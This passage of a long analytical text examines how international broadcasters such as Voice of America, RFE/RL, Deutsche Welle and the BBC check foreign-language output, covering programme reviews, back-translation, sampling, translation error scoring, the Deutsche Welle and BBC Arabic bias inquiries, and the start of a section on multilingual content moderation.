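Alhurra's governing board expected an annual programme review that the channel never completed. Voice of America had an office for such reviews. In 2006 its nine analysts had to examine each of the broadcaster's 44 language services once a year, along with the American radio and television stations for Cuba. They reviewed programmes after broadcast, so they could not stop a bad one, but they could tell the language service what to change in later programmes.

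### A programme review at Voice of America

*The International Broadcasting Bureau's Office of Performance Review* (2006), by the State Department Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. About three months before a review, the office's research director planned an audience study, which an outside contractor carried out in the target country. The contractor surveyed between 1,500 and more than 4,000 people and asked a focus group of seven to discuss the programmes. A panel of seven or eight people listened for a week and gave marks every day. The study usually also included control listeners, who lived elsewhere but knew the country's language and culture.

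Meanwhile, the office's own analysts, who did not have to know the language, reviewed several weeks of programmes. They studied the programme logs for balance, timeliness and variety, listened to the broadcasts and interviewed the staff.

The office combined everyone's marks into a score from 0 to 4. Content marks were for matters such as news handling and coverage of the target country, and production marks were for voices, pace and music. The table shows the weight of each mark in the total.

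| Who gave the mark | Content | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Listener panel | 25% | 10% |
| Control listeners | 10% | 10% |
| The office's analysts | 30% | 15% |

People who knew the language therefore supplied 55 per cent of the score, but the analysts' mark for content carried more weight than any other single mark. If an analyst raised that mark by a third of a point, the total rose by 0.1, enough to lift a language service from 2.6 ("fair to good") to 2.7 ("good").

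The language service's staff discussed the results in a meeting of about three hours with the researchers, the analysts, and the departments responsible for transmission and marketing. Within ten days, the director of Voice of America or a deputy agreed an action plan with the heads of the service. The plan might call for the service to watch its broadcast volume, or for the central news division to provide more material about a region. Three months later the same people met again to review progress, and the office reported the outcome to the broadcaster and its governing board.

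The recommendations were not binding. Language services and support departments complied with 81 per cent of them in 2004, which disappointed the inspectors because everyone involved had agreed to the plans. Most carried out a recommendation only if it cost little or nothing. The scores had very little effect on budgets, which followed foreign policy priorities. Some officials wrongly believed that a score of 2.6 had caused a language service to be closed or reduced.

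Separating the reviews from the budget made them less powerful but probably more honest. A head of service who expects a low score to lead to job cuts has reason to hide problems from the reviewer. Most heads of service told the inspectors that they welcomed an outside opinion, and the inspectors saw people solve problems during the meetings.

Many of the language services' representatives objected to being judged by analysts who did not understand the broadcasts. The analysts replied that they could assess sound quality, pace and the length of items without knowing the language, and could learn from the logs which subjects a programme covered. If a question arose about the exact words, they could order a back-translation. This was a weak answer, because an analyst who cannot follow a programme will often not know when its wording needs checking.

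RFE/RL reviewed its programmes with a panel of three staff members and a contractor who was fluent in the language, and gave English translations to panel members who were not. The inspectors thought complete back-translations or fluent co-reviewers would also improve the reviews at Voice of America, but they did not formally recommend either.

Voice of America used fluent reviewers for some spot checks, usually after a complaint. When one foreign government complained to an American embassy about biased reporting, the office hired three people who knew the language to listen to nearly 30 hours of recordings. Such a check could contradict the office's annual review.

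### Twenty-three reviews out of 47

In 2018 Radio Televisión Martí, the American broadcaster to Cuba, aired an antisemitic video. The head of its parent agency, the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), found out months later, after the national press had reported it. In April 2019 the agency issued common rules for reviews at all its networks. An office outside each language service's editorial chain of command was to review the service at least once a year. The service would first assess itself, and the reviewers would then examine "a diverse sample" of its output from a set period. They would present their findings in person and write a report with an action plan that named who had to do what by when. The agency's Office of Policy and Research oversees the process, according to GAO's *Additional Actions Needed to Improve Oversight of Broadcasting Networks* (2021).

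The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Inspection of the U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2020) found that most content at the agency's networks went through at least two levels of editing before publication. At Voice of America, an editor in the language service or the central newsroom typically checked a reporter's work before a copy editor did. But Voice of America reviewed only 23 of its 47 language services in 2019. It relied on a single analyst for each review, whereas RFE/RL used a panel and Radio Free Asia added three outside experts for each language. Voice of America blamed a staff shortage and wanted one analyst for every seven language services, or about seven in all.

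Two editors are less of a safeguard if they belong to the same language service and share its assumptions, as the senior editors of RFE's Hungarian desk did in 1956. An outside review is meant to catch what such editors have stopped noticing, but in 2019 half of the language services did not have one. American law forbids the inspectors to evaluate the political perspective of broadcasts, so they examined only whether the checks existed and took place, and could not say whether the journalism had suffered.

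Voice of America agreed to a recommendation that it review every language service each year. *Targeted Inspection of the U.S. Agency for Global Media* (2022), the follow-up by the State Department Office of Inspector General, covered June 2020 to November 2021 and found further problems. Some analysts reviewed content in languages they did not know, without the professional translations that the 2019 rules required. Some self-assessments were missing. Staff could not produce any written action plans and said they dealt with problems in meetings and emails. They blamed a 2020 hiring freeze for the state of the reviews.

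Voice of America also had a standards editor, who was responsible for the journalism of all 47 language services but had no written authority over them. The services occasionally ignored the editor's guidance. In February 2020 the standards editor confirmed a case of suspected plagiarism in the Africa division, and the broadcaster took eight months to remove the material. In another case, suspicions about a contract reporter arose in July 2020, but the network and the agency did not act until June 2021, when an outside journalist writing about the case contacted them.

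The inspectors made four recommendations to Voice of America in 2022: complete the annual reviews according to the rules, write an action plan for each, write procedures for dealing with lapses, and clarify the standards editor's authority. USAGM accepted all four. The State Department Office of Inspector General has since recorded the procedures for lapses as implemented. It still listed the recommendations on completing the reviews and writing action plans as open.

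The number of reviews did improve. USAGM's *FY 2024 Agency Performance Report* (2025) records 77 completed reviews out of 79 expected across all its networks, or 97.5 per cent, after 98 per cent the year before. Voice of America missed only one, for its Kurdish service, because of staff changes. The figure measures how many reports the networks submitted, not how many reviewers knew the language or how many language services changed anything afterwards.

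These figures describe the agency before President Trump's executive order of 14 March 2025. *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, maintained by the campaigners at Save VOA, begins with that order. The next day the agency put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, and most of the language services stopped broadcasting. In November 2026 the appeals court found the dismissal of the director, Michael Abramowitz, unlawful. His dismissal was part of what *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* (Hoyt, 2026) calls a "massive teardown" of the parent agency. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) put the agency's full-time staff at 804. A later audit by the State Department Office of Inspector General found that the cuts had also affected the agency's financial reporting.

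### What back-translation reveals

A manager can find many errors of fact by comparing a back-translation with the central copy. Wrong numbers, names and dates usually still appear in the back-translation. An accurate back-translation also shows where a plan has been changed to a decision, as in the BBC's Turkish report on North Korea.

Other errors disappear in back-translation, as the partisan name for Orva would. If a journalist translates "martyr" as "shaheed" and the back-translator turns it into "martyr" again, the manager will think the translation is perfect.

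Tone is harder still to check, because the back-translator may choose English words that sound natural. An Arabic report full of religious phrases can come back as sober English prose, while a literal version of the same report can make ordinary expressions sound fanatical. The manager is judging the back-translator's style as much as the journalist's. The back-translator may also settle how to translate a disputed word, which is the question the manager wanted to examine. If an interviewee says "Yahud" (literally "Jews") and the back-translation has "Israelis", an English-speaking manager will not know that there was a choice to make.

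Notes like those of Cheesman and Nohl's researchers help because they can show where a word has other meanings. A manager can also commission two independent back-translations and ask about the passages where they differ. Both methods add to the cost of checking. The 2020 inspection had already found spot checks expensive for networks with many languages, because the networks had to hire outside native speakers to translate.

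A manager can spot omissions only by comparing the back-translation with the original. Without that comparison, nobody would have noticed that the BBC's Turkish trans-editor had cut John McCain's reason for attacking Obama.

### How many items to check

Nobody can back-translate everything, so reviewers take a sample. How large it has to be depends mainly on how common the faults are. Suppose that 1 per cent of a language service's articles contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer picks articles at random. Each article has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that all of *n* articles are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty article, the reviewer needs

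0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and therefore has to read 299 articles. If 5 per cent of articles were faulty, 59 would be enough. If one in a thousand were, the reviewer would need 2,995.

The BBC's Arabic service publishes 299 online articles in about 23 days. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours. Reading as many from each of the BBC's 43 language services would take more than 2,100 hours, which is over a year's work for one person, who would also need to know all the languages.

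The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who works from back-translations and misses half the faults needs to check 598 articles to have the same chance of finding a fault.

Finding a fault is also easier than measuring how common faults are. If a reviewer reads 299 articles and finds three bad ones, the best estimate of the fault rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The sample can't show whether this language service is better than another where the reviewer found five, and a ranking of 43 departments based on such figures would mostly reflect chance.

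Voice of America's analysts reviewed several weeks of programmes rather than a random sample of this kind, and the 2019 rules asked for a diverse sample from a set period. This is a sensible way to get to know a language service, but it can miss faults, which tend to cluster in particular periods. A reviewer who had studied RFE's Hungarian programmes in the spring of 1956 would have had little to report. Griffith rated 18 per cent of the programmes from the month after the uprising began as poor or worse, so a reviewer who picked fifteen of them at random would have had about a 95 per cent chance of hearing at least one of the bad ones.

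During a crisis, checking even a small sample of a language service's output is useful if someone who knows the language does it in time. But reviewers are hardest to find during crises, as Radio Free Europe's managers learned in 1956. In 2023, the State Department Office of Inspector General reported that staff shortages and crisis conditions had led to lapses from editorial policy on Voice of America's Russian-language website.

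A reviewer can find more faults in a sample of the same size by choosing the riskiest material, such as reports on a war between two countries the service broadcasts to, because more of those articles contain faults. But the reviewer can't then use the result to estimate the language service's overall error rate. An organisation that wants to do both has to take two samples and keep the results separate.

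### Penalty points for translation errors

Localizers can judge a text more exactly, because they usually have an original to compare it with. Their main international standard, ISO 17100 (2015), governs how translation companies work. It requires a second person who knows both languages to compare the whole translation with the original before delivery. The client can then check samples of what it receives. This check is needed even when the company is certified, because a company can follow the procedure and still deliver a poor translation.

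Many clients check translations using a list of error types. The best known, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), grew out of a research project funded by the European Union. It sorts errors into groups such as accuracy, terminology, style and local conventions. Local conventions include date formats and abbreviations, which Netflix sets rules for in its style guides. The evaluator marks each error, assigns it a type and rates its severity. ISO 5060, a standard published in 2024, gives general guidance on evaluating human and machine translations in this way.

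Each level of severity carries a number of penalty points. A common scale gives 1 point for a minor error, which a reader notices but easily gets past, and 5 for a major one, which changes the meaning or confuses the reader. Suppose that an evaluator finds four minor errors and two major ones in a passage of 1,000 words:

(4 × 1) + (2 × 5) = 14 points per 1,000 words

In a 2,500-word passage, the same errors would give 5.6 points per 1,000 words. The client decides in advance how many points it will accept, and can set a lower limit for a medical leaflet than for a hotel website.

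The weights reflect the client's priorities. A text with fourteen misplaced commas also scores 14, although most editors would rather publish it than one with two sentences that say the wrong thing. A client that agrees can raise the penalty for major errors to 10, so that the text with the two wrong sentences scores 24. Many schemes also have a category of critical errors, often worth 25 points, so that one dangerous mistake fails an otherwise clean text.

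The score is less precise than it looks. If a second evaluator rates one of the two major errors as minor, the total falls from 14 to 10, and a translation that had failed under a limit of 12 passes. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014) found that trained annotators often disagreed about which words an error covered, which type it belonged to, and whether it was an error at all.

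The choice of evaluators also affects the scores. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to machine translations that crowd workers had already rated. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. A client who hires cheap evaluators may therefore get scores that are consistent but favour the wrong translator. The usual remedy is to have the evaluators mark the same trial passage and discuss their differences before they start.

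The score still has a practical advantage over the general marks at Voice of America, which gave an editor who disputed a 2.6 little to argue with. It comes with a list of errors, which is often more useful than the total, so a translator who disputes 14 points can challenge each of six marked passages.

### Stories that nobody wrote

A penalty score works for broadcasters only where a journalist has translated closely, as with a quotation or a machine draft. It does not suit trans-editing. An evaluator who applied the list strictly to the BBC's short Tamil report on Obama's appointments would mark most of the missing sentences as omissions. Nearly all those cuts were legitimate, and the one that mattered, which removed the criticism of Rahm Emanuel, would be hard to pick out among them. Original reporting has no source text to score it against.

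Biased selection can pass all of these checks. Suppose a language service accurately translates every story about one side's dead and never picks up a story about the other side's. Each article would score close to zero penalty points. A random sample of 299 articles would contain no faulty ones, because the fault is the omission of stories the service never published.

This happened at RFE/RL's Tajik service, according to the inspectors' 2020 report. Complaints to the inspector general's hotline led RFE/RL to investigate the service in November 2015. RFE/RL concluded that the director was blocking stories critical of the government or the president's family, for fear that Tajikistan would close the local bureau. Managers counselled the staff about journalistic standards, but the problems continued until March 2019, when outside journalists and observers published articles and complained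 to the American embassy. After an outside review, the director and two other senior editors left.

RFE/RL had one of the two most thorough annual review systems in the agency. Yet complaints prompted action both times, and the parent agency's leaders learned of the problem only when it became public. A reviewer who knew Tajik politics might have wondered why the president's family never appeared in the news. But a short absence proves little, since any newsroom may have nothing solid to report in a given month.

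To check story selection, a reviewer needs a list of stories that the language service could have run. The list can come from the central newsroom's copy or from another language service that covers the same events. In an internal study, the BBC compared its Arabic output with its English output. Comparing story selection requires less back-translation than checking wording, because a first look needs only the headline and a one-line summary of each story. It works less well for local news, which the central newsroom may never have covered.

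RFE/RL made this kind of comparison during the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began in September 2020. Its Armenian and Azerbaijani services exchanged reports, and its standards editor monitored both for balance. Each service carried stories about civilian casualties on the other side, despite anger and threats from parts of its own audience. In 2022 the inspectors presented this as a success, although the law did not allow them to assess the coverage themselves.

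## Complaints and outside inquiries at two Arabic services

At RFE/RL's Tajik service, the senior editors left only after outsiders had complained in public. Outsiders also forced inquiries into the Arabic services of Deutsche Welle and the BBC, both over Israel. Deutsche Welle's inquiry began with what its journalists had written on their private accounts. The BBC inquiry concerned what the Arabic service had published and how this differed from the English output.

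### Deutsche Welle's three investigators

On 30 November 2021 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, quoted social media comments it attributed to members of Deutsche Welle's Arabic service. Some appeared to play down the Holocaust or repeat anti-Jewish stereotypes, according to AP's *German broadcaster DW urged to act against antisemitism* (2022). Within days Deutsche Welle suspended five people, four of them from the Arabic service, and its director general, Peter Limbourg, commissioned an outside inquiry.

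The two investigators Limbourg named were Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal justice minister, and Ahmad Mansour, an Arab-Israeli psychologist known in Germany for his work on extremism and antisemitism. The published findings also named Mansour's wife, Beatrice, a jurist with whom he ran a consultancy called Mind Prevention. Mansour later confirmed to Arab48, a Palestinian news site, that the contract had gone to the consultancy. Arab48's investigation appeared in The New Arab (2023).

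In the two months it had, the panel interviewed members of the Arabic service and examined employees' posts and their comments in other media. It also reviewed some of Deutsche Welle's journalism and its partner broadcasters in the Middle East and North Africa. To decide what counted as antisemitic, it used the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Some of the examples attached to the definition concern statements about Israel, which is why critics say people use the definition to suppress legitimate criticism of the country.

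The panel reported on 7 February 2022. According to Deutsche Welle's *Presentation of the investigation report of antisemitism allegations* (2022), the panel found no structural antisemitism in the Arabic service and no fundamental antisemitic tendency in its reporting, but it did find mistakes in recruitment, research and the choice of guests. It considered the five suspensions justified and recommended that the broadcaster examine eight more cases.

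The panel used "no structural antisemitism" to mean that the individual cases did not extend to the rest of the department. At the press conference, Mansour said the department had more than 200 staff. At most twelve of the thirteen people under suspicion worked there, about 6 per cent of the staff. But the names came from a newspaper and the panel's own research, so this percentage does not show how common antisemitic views were in the department. The panel also wanted better recruitment, a restructured department and a "new beginning", which are odd remedies if the problem was limited to a few individuals.

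### Dismissals and a ten-point plan

Limbourg announced that the five would no longer work for Deutsche Welle. The head of the Arabic service offered to step down, and Limbourg accepted, according to Deutsche Welle's *Independent probe finds no structural antisemitism at DW* (2022). A week later the broadcaster dismissed two more Palestinian journalists.

Limbourg also presented a ten-point plan. Deutsche Welle would adopt a definition of antisemitism, tighten its code of conduct and make staff learn it, and require its partners to recognise the code. It would hire more staff for its Israel office and set up a team of experts to give antisemitism and Israel's right to exist more prominence in its journalism. Josef Schuster, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, asked for a first progress report within three months.

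Most of these measures concerned who worked for Deutsche Welle, what they were allowed to say and whom it worked with. This was reasonable, since the newspaper's report had been about staff. But a journalist's opinions and private posts are not a reliable guide to whether their reporting is fair. Somebody has to read a sample of what the Arabic service publishes to find out whether it kept to the common standard.

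Deutsche Welle's revised code, announced in September 2022, required employees to support Israel's right to exist, according to The Forward's *Germany’s public broadcaster mandates that all employees support Israel’s right to exist*. A member of the Arabic service, whom Arab48 did not name, said the code did not clearly distinguish antisemitism from criticism of Israel, and that journalists were unsure whether they could write "the occupation" or "occupied territories". He also said that during the inquiry some colleagues had preferred not to cover Israel and Palestine at all. If this single anonymous account is accurate, an inquiry into private posts changed which stories were covered without anyone ordering it.

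### Objections to the panel

The dismissed journalists and their supporters objected first to Mansour. +972 Magazine's *‘All the questions were about Israel’* quoted employees who considered him biased towards Israel and hostile to Muslims, and cited an interview in which he had said that "some Arabs are savages and some are not". Deutsche Welle replied that it was confident the panel had worked objectively. Mansour had received several German awards, including a medal from Düsseldorf's Jewish community. He rejected the charge that the inquiry would lead to censorship. Cohen (2022), *‘This Wasn’t Legitimate Criticism of Israel,’ Says Psychologist Who Led Antisemitism Probe*, quotes him as saying that it was "far too easy to assume the role of a victim now".

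The objections to the panel's procedure are easier to assess because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of Mansour. Maram Salem, one of the five, said that Mansour never asked about the posts attributed to her, but asked how her parents had raised her, what she thought of Hamas and whether the death of an Israeli child would make her sad. Other employees said he had asked whether they supported one state or two. Such questions are a poor way to find out whether someone has published an antisemitic remark, and they could lead people to suspect that the panel was judging political opinions.

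Salem was interviewed in Arabic, but the record was in German. She said that Beatrice Mansour wrote down what her husband, the investigator, dictated, and that no professional translator took part. If so, the person who asked the questions also decided how the answers would read to anyone who knew only German. A recording and a second translator would have been cheap and would have protected both Salem and the investigator.

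According to +972 Magazine, the published report listed the staff's comments without context and did not say who had written which. One claimed that Jews control people's minds through the arts, the media and music. Others complained that Palestinians were suffering for Europe's atrocities, or only used a hashtag against the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Five people lost their jobs, but a reader could not tell whether one person had written all the worst comments or several had written one each.

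Arab48 asked Moshe Zuckermann, a German-Israeli historian and sociologist, to reassess eleven statements that the panel had judged antisemitic, and he found that two were. He used the Jerusalem Declaration, a rival definition that distinguishes antisemitism from criticism of Israel differently. He had signed the declaration himself, and Arab48 was openly critical of the inquiry, so his count is no more neutral than the panel's. Both the judge and the definition had changed, so the gap between eleven and two cannot be attributed to the definition alone. But the gap is very large for a disciplinary matter, and staff could hardly have known in advance which test would apply to them.

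The panel also criticised five articles on Deutsche Welle's German-language website. One described the protests on Gaza's border in 2018 and 2019 as the work of Palestinian civil society. The panel objected that Hamas had organised them and that Gaza had no independent civil society. According to +972 Magazine, a United Nations inquiry had supported the article's account. If so, the panel criticised an accurate statement. The panel's criticism of the German-language site also weakens the idea that one department had departed from a standard that the others followed.

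### The labour courts disagree

Several of the dismissed journalists sued. In July 2022 a court in Bonn ruled that Deutsche Welle had dismissed Salem unlawfully, and the broadcaster settled another case, according to *Berlin Court Finds Deutsche Welle Unlawfully Dismissed Journalist Farah Maraqa* by ELSC, a legal group that supported one of the claimants. Salem said she learned which posts Deutsche Welle held against her only because the court made the broadcaster produce them, and that the posts criticized Germany.

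Farah Maraqa had refused to meet the panel. The German press had quoted old newspaper columns in which she compared Israel to a cancer and wrote that she would join Islamic State if it drove the Israelis out. She replied that the columns were sarcastic and had been quoted out of context. In September 2022 the Berlin Labour Court ruled for her without having to settle that dispute. She had written the columns before she began freelancing for Deutsche Welle in 2017, so she had not broken her contract, and the broadcaster had not consulted its staff council properly, according to The New Arab's *Berlin court rules in favour of Palestinian journalist dismissed by Deutsche Welle*. Deutsche Welle appealed and lost in June 2023.

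Ten months later, another chamber of the same appeal court reached the opposite result in the case of a senior editor in the Arabic service. The editor had freelanced for Deutsche Welle since 2005 and became an employee in 2021. Between 2014 and 2019 he had posted about Israel on his private accounts, and he deleted some of the posts in 2022. According to Pelke's (2024) summary of the ruling in a German law journal, the judges considered the posts antisemitic and said that they denied Israel's right to exist. They held that an editor must respect his broadcaster's basic aims even in private, and that the posts could go on damaging Deutsche Welle's reputation because they had remained public after he signed his contract. The court upheld his immediate dismissal and did not allow a further appeal.

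The German law firm Buse calls the case law inconsistent in *Instand dismissal for privately venting on social media?* It might matter that the editor was already working for Deutsche Welle when he wrote his posts and Maraqa was not. But the chamber that ruled against him relied on the posts' continuing effect, and an old column on a newspaper's website can also have a continuing effect.

The judges in these cases had to decide whether an employer could end a contract. They could do that without examining any of the Arabic service's news reports, so none of the judgments settles the editorial question.

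Complaints about Deutsche Welle's journalism have continued. An association of Jewish journalists lodged a formal complaint about its coverage, especially on social media, and in September 2026 demanded an independent review. The association said that Deutsche Welle had deleted only one of the disputed items and promised to revise another, according to Jüdische Allgemeine's *Unabhängige Prüfung der Nahost-Berichterstattung der Deutschen Welle gefordert* (2026). In December the same newspaper reported, in *»Genügt nicht unseren hohen journalistischen Ansprüchen«* (2026), that Deutsche Welle had interviewed the head of the Gaza Media Office on Instagram without disclosing his links to Hamas. Unlike the posts of 2021, this omission was a plain lapse in published work, which an editor could have corrected by adding half a sentence.

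### How complaints reach the BBC

Someone who objects to a BBC report first complains to the BBC. If its replies don't settle the matter, they can go to the Executive Complaints Unit, which is separate from the programme makers and gives the BBC's final answer. Complaints about programmes aimed at British audiences can then go to the regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom does not regulate the World Service, so a complaint about an Arabic article goes no further than the BBC.

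Lord Grade, who has chaired both the BBC and Ofcom, accused BBC Arabic of bias against Israel and called for wholesale reform of how the BBC handles complaints (Prinsley, 2026, *BBC Arabic ‘got it very wrong’ over Israel coverage says Lord Grade*).

An outside referee would help complainants who distrust the BBC, but it would not make complaints a better guide to where the faults are. In October 2024, for example, the English-language current affairs programme *Panorama* joined two parts of a speech by Donald Trump so that they sounded like one direct call for violence. According to an MP who later questioned witnesses about it, nobody had complained about the programme before the press reported the edit in November 2025. The BBC then received about 500 complaints. The programme had not changed, so the rise in complaints reflected the publicity the fault had received.

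People who complain about Arabic output must know the language and have time to follow the coverage. Many of them belong to groups that watch the BBC for bias in one direction. Their examples may all be genuine and still give a lopsided picture. A complaint also has to be about a specific item, so complaints are poorly suited to raising stories that a service never ran.

### The Prescott memo

The edit became public through a memo by Michael Prescott, a former political journalist. For three years he and Caroline Daniel, formerly of the *Financial Times*, had advised the BBC committee that oversees editorial standards. After leaving in the summer of 2025, he wrote the 19-page memo to the BBC's board about problems he thought management was ignoring. He later sent it to Ofcom and the government department responsible for broadcasting. It appeared in *The Daily Telegraph* six days later, and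 the director general and the head of BBC News resigned.

One of the problems was BBC Arabic. The memo quoted an internal comparison of the service's coverage of the war in Gaza with the BBC's English coverage. The committee received such reports from David Grossman, a former BBC television reporter it employed as a researcher. On 24 November 2025, Prescott and Daniel told MPs how these reports came about (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

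Prescott stressed that he had not chosen the subjects. The whole committee had agreed on nearly all of them, without knowing what Grossman would find. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked topics to suit his politics, but it doesn't show that he summarised the results fairly. Daniel said that Grossman's reports were quick, ad hoc research meant to prompt a discussion, not to be comprehensive. Prescott selected what he called "edited highlights" from these reports. He admitted that on the American election he had mentioned only the problems and left out Grossman's praise. An MP quoted Grossman as calling the BBC's coverage of the election issues "generally excellent".

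The examples from BBC Arabic went through the same two rounds of selection. Grossman chose what to examine from a large output, and Prescott chose what to pass on to the board. Readers therefore can't use the memo to estimate how often the service failed to report something important. But the selection doesn't make any example false, and an important omission is a failure even if the rest of the service's work was good.

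The two advisers also disagreed about how managers responded. Prescott said that when Grossman reported on Gaza or the American election, managers neither found factual errors nor refuted his reasoning: "They just disagreed with them and did not do anything." Daniel thought that managers had taken impartiality very seriously, debated the findings and acted on them, although she was speaking mainly about the election. The BBC's chairman, Samir Shah, has since promised to go through the memo point by point. Munro conceded that some of the BBC's journalism about the Hamas attack never appeared in Arabic, which suggests that at least part of the criticism was right.

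The BBC's handling of the Trump edit supports Prescott's complaint about slowness. Grossman reported the edit to the committee in January 2025. Managers still defended it in May, and the BBC did not accept that it was misleading until after the leak. Everyone involved could understand the speech and compare the two versions in a few minutes. Managers took ten months to accept a fault in English, so an outsider has little reason to expect a quicker answer about a paragraph in Arabic, which most of them cannot read.

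The edit also shows that a reviewer has to know the subject being covered. Prescott had watched the programme, thought it unbalanced and asked for a review, but he did not notice the join. Grossman noticed it because he had covered the election and knew the material. A reviewer of BBC Arabic needs to know the war equally well, in addition to knowing Arabic.

### Critics on the other side

Other critics think that the BBC favours Israel. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* (2025) accepts that the BBC has long known of problems at its Arabic service, but complains that detailed studies finding a bias towards Israel "tend to sink without trace". Prospect also objects that the committee that received Grossman's reports included the director general and the head of news, who were responsible for the journalism under review. Another member, Sir Robbie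 Gibb, had worked for a Conservative prime minister and made no pretence of being impartial about Israel. At the parliamentary hearing, Rupa Huq, a Labour MP, contrasted the memo's examples with the very different concerns in a letter from 400 BBC employees.

Criticism from both sides is especially weak evidence that coverage is balanced when a broadcaster works in many languages, although broadcasters sometimes treat it as evidence. People who find the Arabic service hostile to Israel and people who find the English output too favorable to it may both be right.

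If they are, the internal comparison used a faulty standard. Grossman's evidence showed where the Arabic output differed from the English, which could reveal a fault in the Arabic service only if the English coverage was sound. A reviewer who starts with the English stories and looks for them in Arabic will find only the Arabic service's omissions. A fairer comparison would also start with the Arabic stories and look for them in English. If the Arabic service reported an Israeli air strike that the English site never covered, that would then count as a possible failure by the English site.

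### The overhaul and the Stephens review

The BBC has put Arabic speakers in charge of editorial standards at the World Service and of its Middle East operation. The standards executive can read any Arabic article without asking a deputy what it says, which Alhurra's president could not do. At ten minutes an article, reading everything the Arabic site publishes would take just over two hours a day. One person could in principle do that, but could not also follow the broadcasts and supervise 42 other services. Prescott might not consider the appointments enough. He told MPs that the BBC usually responded to a problem by moving editors around and adjusting the written guidelines, without investigating how the mistake had happened.

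The review that the BBC launched on 2 December 2026 should go further. Sir Jonathan Stephens and four colleagues will examine news, current affairs and World Service output about Israel, Gaza, the West Bank and southern Lebanon. Semblen's *BBC orders independent review of its Israel-Palestine coverage* (2026) lists BBC Arabic as part of the remit. The review covers the period from shortly before the Hamas attack of October 2023 to October 2025. The panel has asked audiences and other interested parties for evidence, Sugarman reports. The review should take about a year, and the BBC will then publish a report, according to Arab News' *BBC to review its coverage of Israel-Palestine conflict* (2026).

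The panel is better placed than either Grossman or Deutsche Welle's investigators. It has about six times as long as the German panel had, and it can compare English and Arabic coverage of the same events. Its independence will still be open to question, since the BBC's board commissioned it. The Jerusalem Post's *BBC to hold independent review of Israeli-Palestinian conflict coverage* notes that Stephens was once the top civil servant at the department responsible for broadcasting. He has experience of the BBC from outside, but this may not reassure people who think the BBC is too close to the government.

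The review is the fourth in a series on particular subjects. Daniel said that the earlier ones took many months and usually involved hundreds of interviews. After the review on immigration, its lead author spent another year advising BBC journalists. Prescott recalled that managers had assured him everyone at the BBC had read the review on taxes and public spending, but when he asked people he knew there, from junior staff to senior figures, he found nobody who had. A report on BBC Arabic will also have to reach journalists in the language they work in.

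### Who read the Arabic and who chose the examples

At Deutsche Welle, one investigator spoke Arabic, and the official record of at least one interview apparently depended on his translation. A newspaper had chosen the first five suspects. At the BBC, the committee received a comparison that most of its members presumably could not check, and the public then saw the parts Prescott had selected. In both cases, anyone disputing the findings could say that another reader of Arabic would have understood the words differently or that another sample would have looked better.

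The Stephens panel can guard against both objections. It could read a random sample of stories as well as the most disputed ones, and publish how it chose them. It could also give the disputed passages to two translators who do not know which side complained. The argument over BBC Arabic would continue, but critics would have to address particular articles instead of the people who picked them.

Even when everyone agrees on what the service published, they still face the harder question of what to compare it with. In March 2026 the World Service's director defended BBC Arabic by saying that it carries Israeli views that its regional rivals omit. This may well be true, and it matters to listeners who would otherwise not hear those views. But the director was comparing the service with its rivals, while the memo compared it with the BBC in English. BBC Arabic could broadcast far more Israeli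 voices than other Arabic channels and still leave out stories that the BBC's own standard required.

Different audiences need different stories. Arabic speakers with relatives in Gaza want to know which crossing is open and which hospital still has power. Nobody expects the English site to cover this in the same detail, and an Arabic editor who gives it the space a feature from London would have taken is serving the audience. The Persian and Arabic services made the same kind of choice in 2008, when they moved the American defence secretary higher in their reports on Obama's appointments.

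That argument is a weaker defence of leaving out Israeli victims or criticism of Hamas. The director claims that the service supplies what is missing elsewhere. If rival channels rarely report these subjects, BBC Arabic's audience has fewer other places to learn about them than a reader in London has, so by the director's reasoning the omissions are more serious.

An editor's reason for dropping a story is usually the best evidence of whether the choice was biased. Any newsroom might drop a story because it had only three people on shift and the ceasefire talks came first. An editor might also drop one because the audience would not like it, a reason Liliane Landor refused to accept for coverage of gay marriage when she ran the language services. The published output doesn't show which reason applied. The Stephens panel can ask the editors, but for stories from October 2023 they will have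 to remember decisions made more than three years earlier.

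## Moderating many languages under one set of platform rules

The Stephens panel has about a year to examine the BBC's coverage of one conflict. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of user content from Facebook in the European Union alone, and software made 81 per cent of those removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software that handles one language badly can affect thousands of people before anyone at the company notices.

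### The path of a post

Suppose a cousin of one of the men shot near Orva writes an angry Facebook post in the local dialect, with some English mixed in. Software has to identify the language to send the post to the right classifier and reviewer. A tool that can identify only the standard language will treat the dialect as standard.

The system then checks for signs that the post breaks a rule. It removes near-identical copies of material that Meta has taken down before. A classifier scores anything new, and depending on the score, the system leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. If Meta has no classifier for the language, the post will probably stay up until someone reports it. If the classifier was trained mainly on another dialect, it may label a local curse as a threat.

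For many languages, developers have little text to train a classifier on. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American research group, studied moderation in four such languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. According to Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Meta and Google have turned to multilingual models, which the companies claim can detect harmful content in dozens of languages. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more text would not be enough, because developers design their models around English and neglect languages with complex word forms and posts that mix languages.

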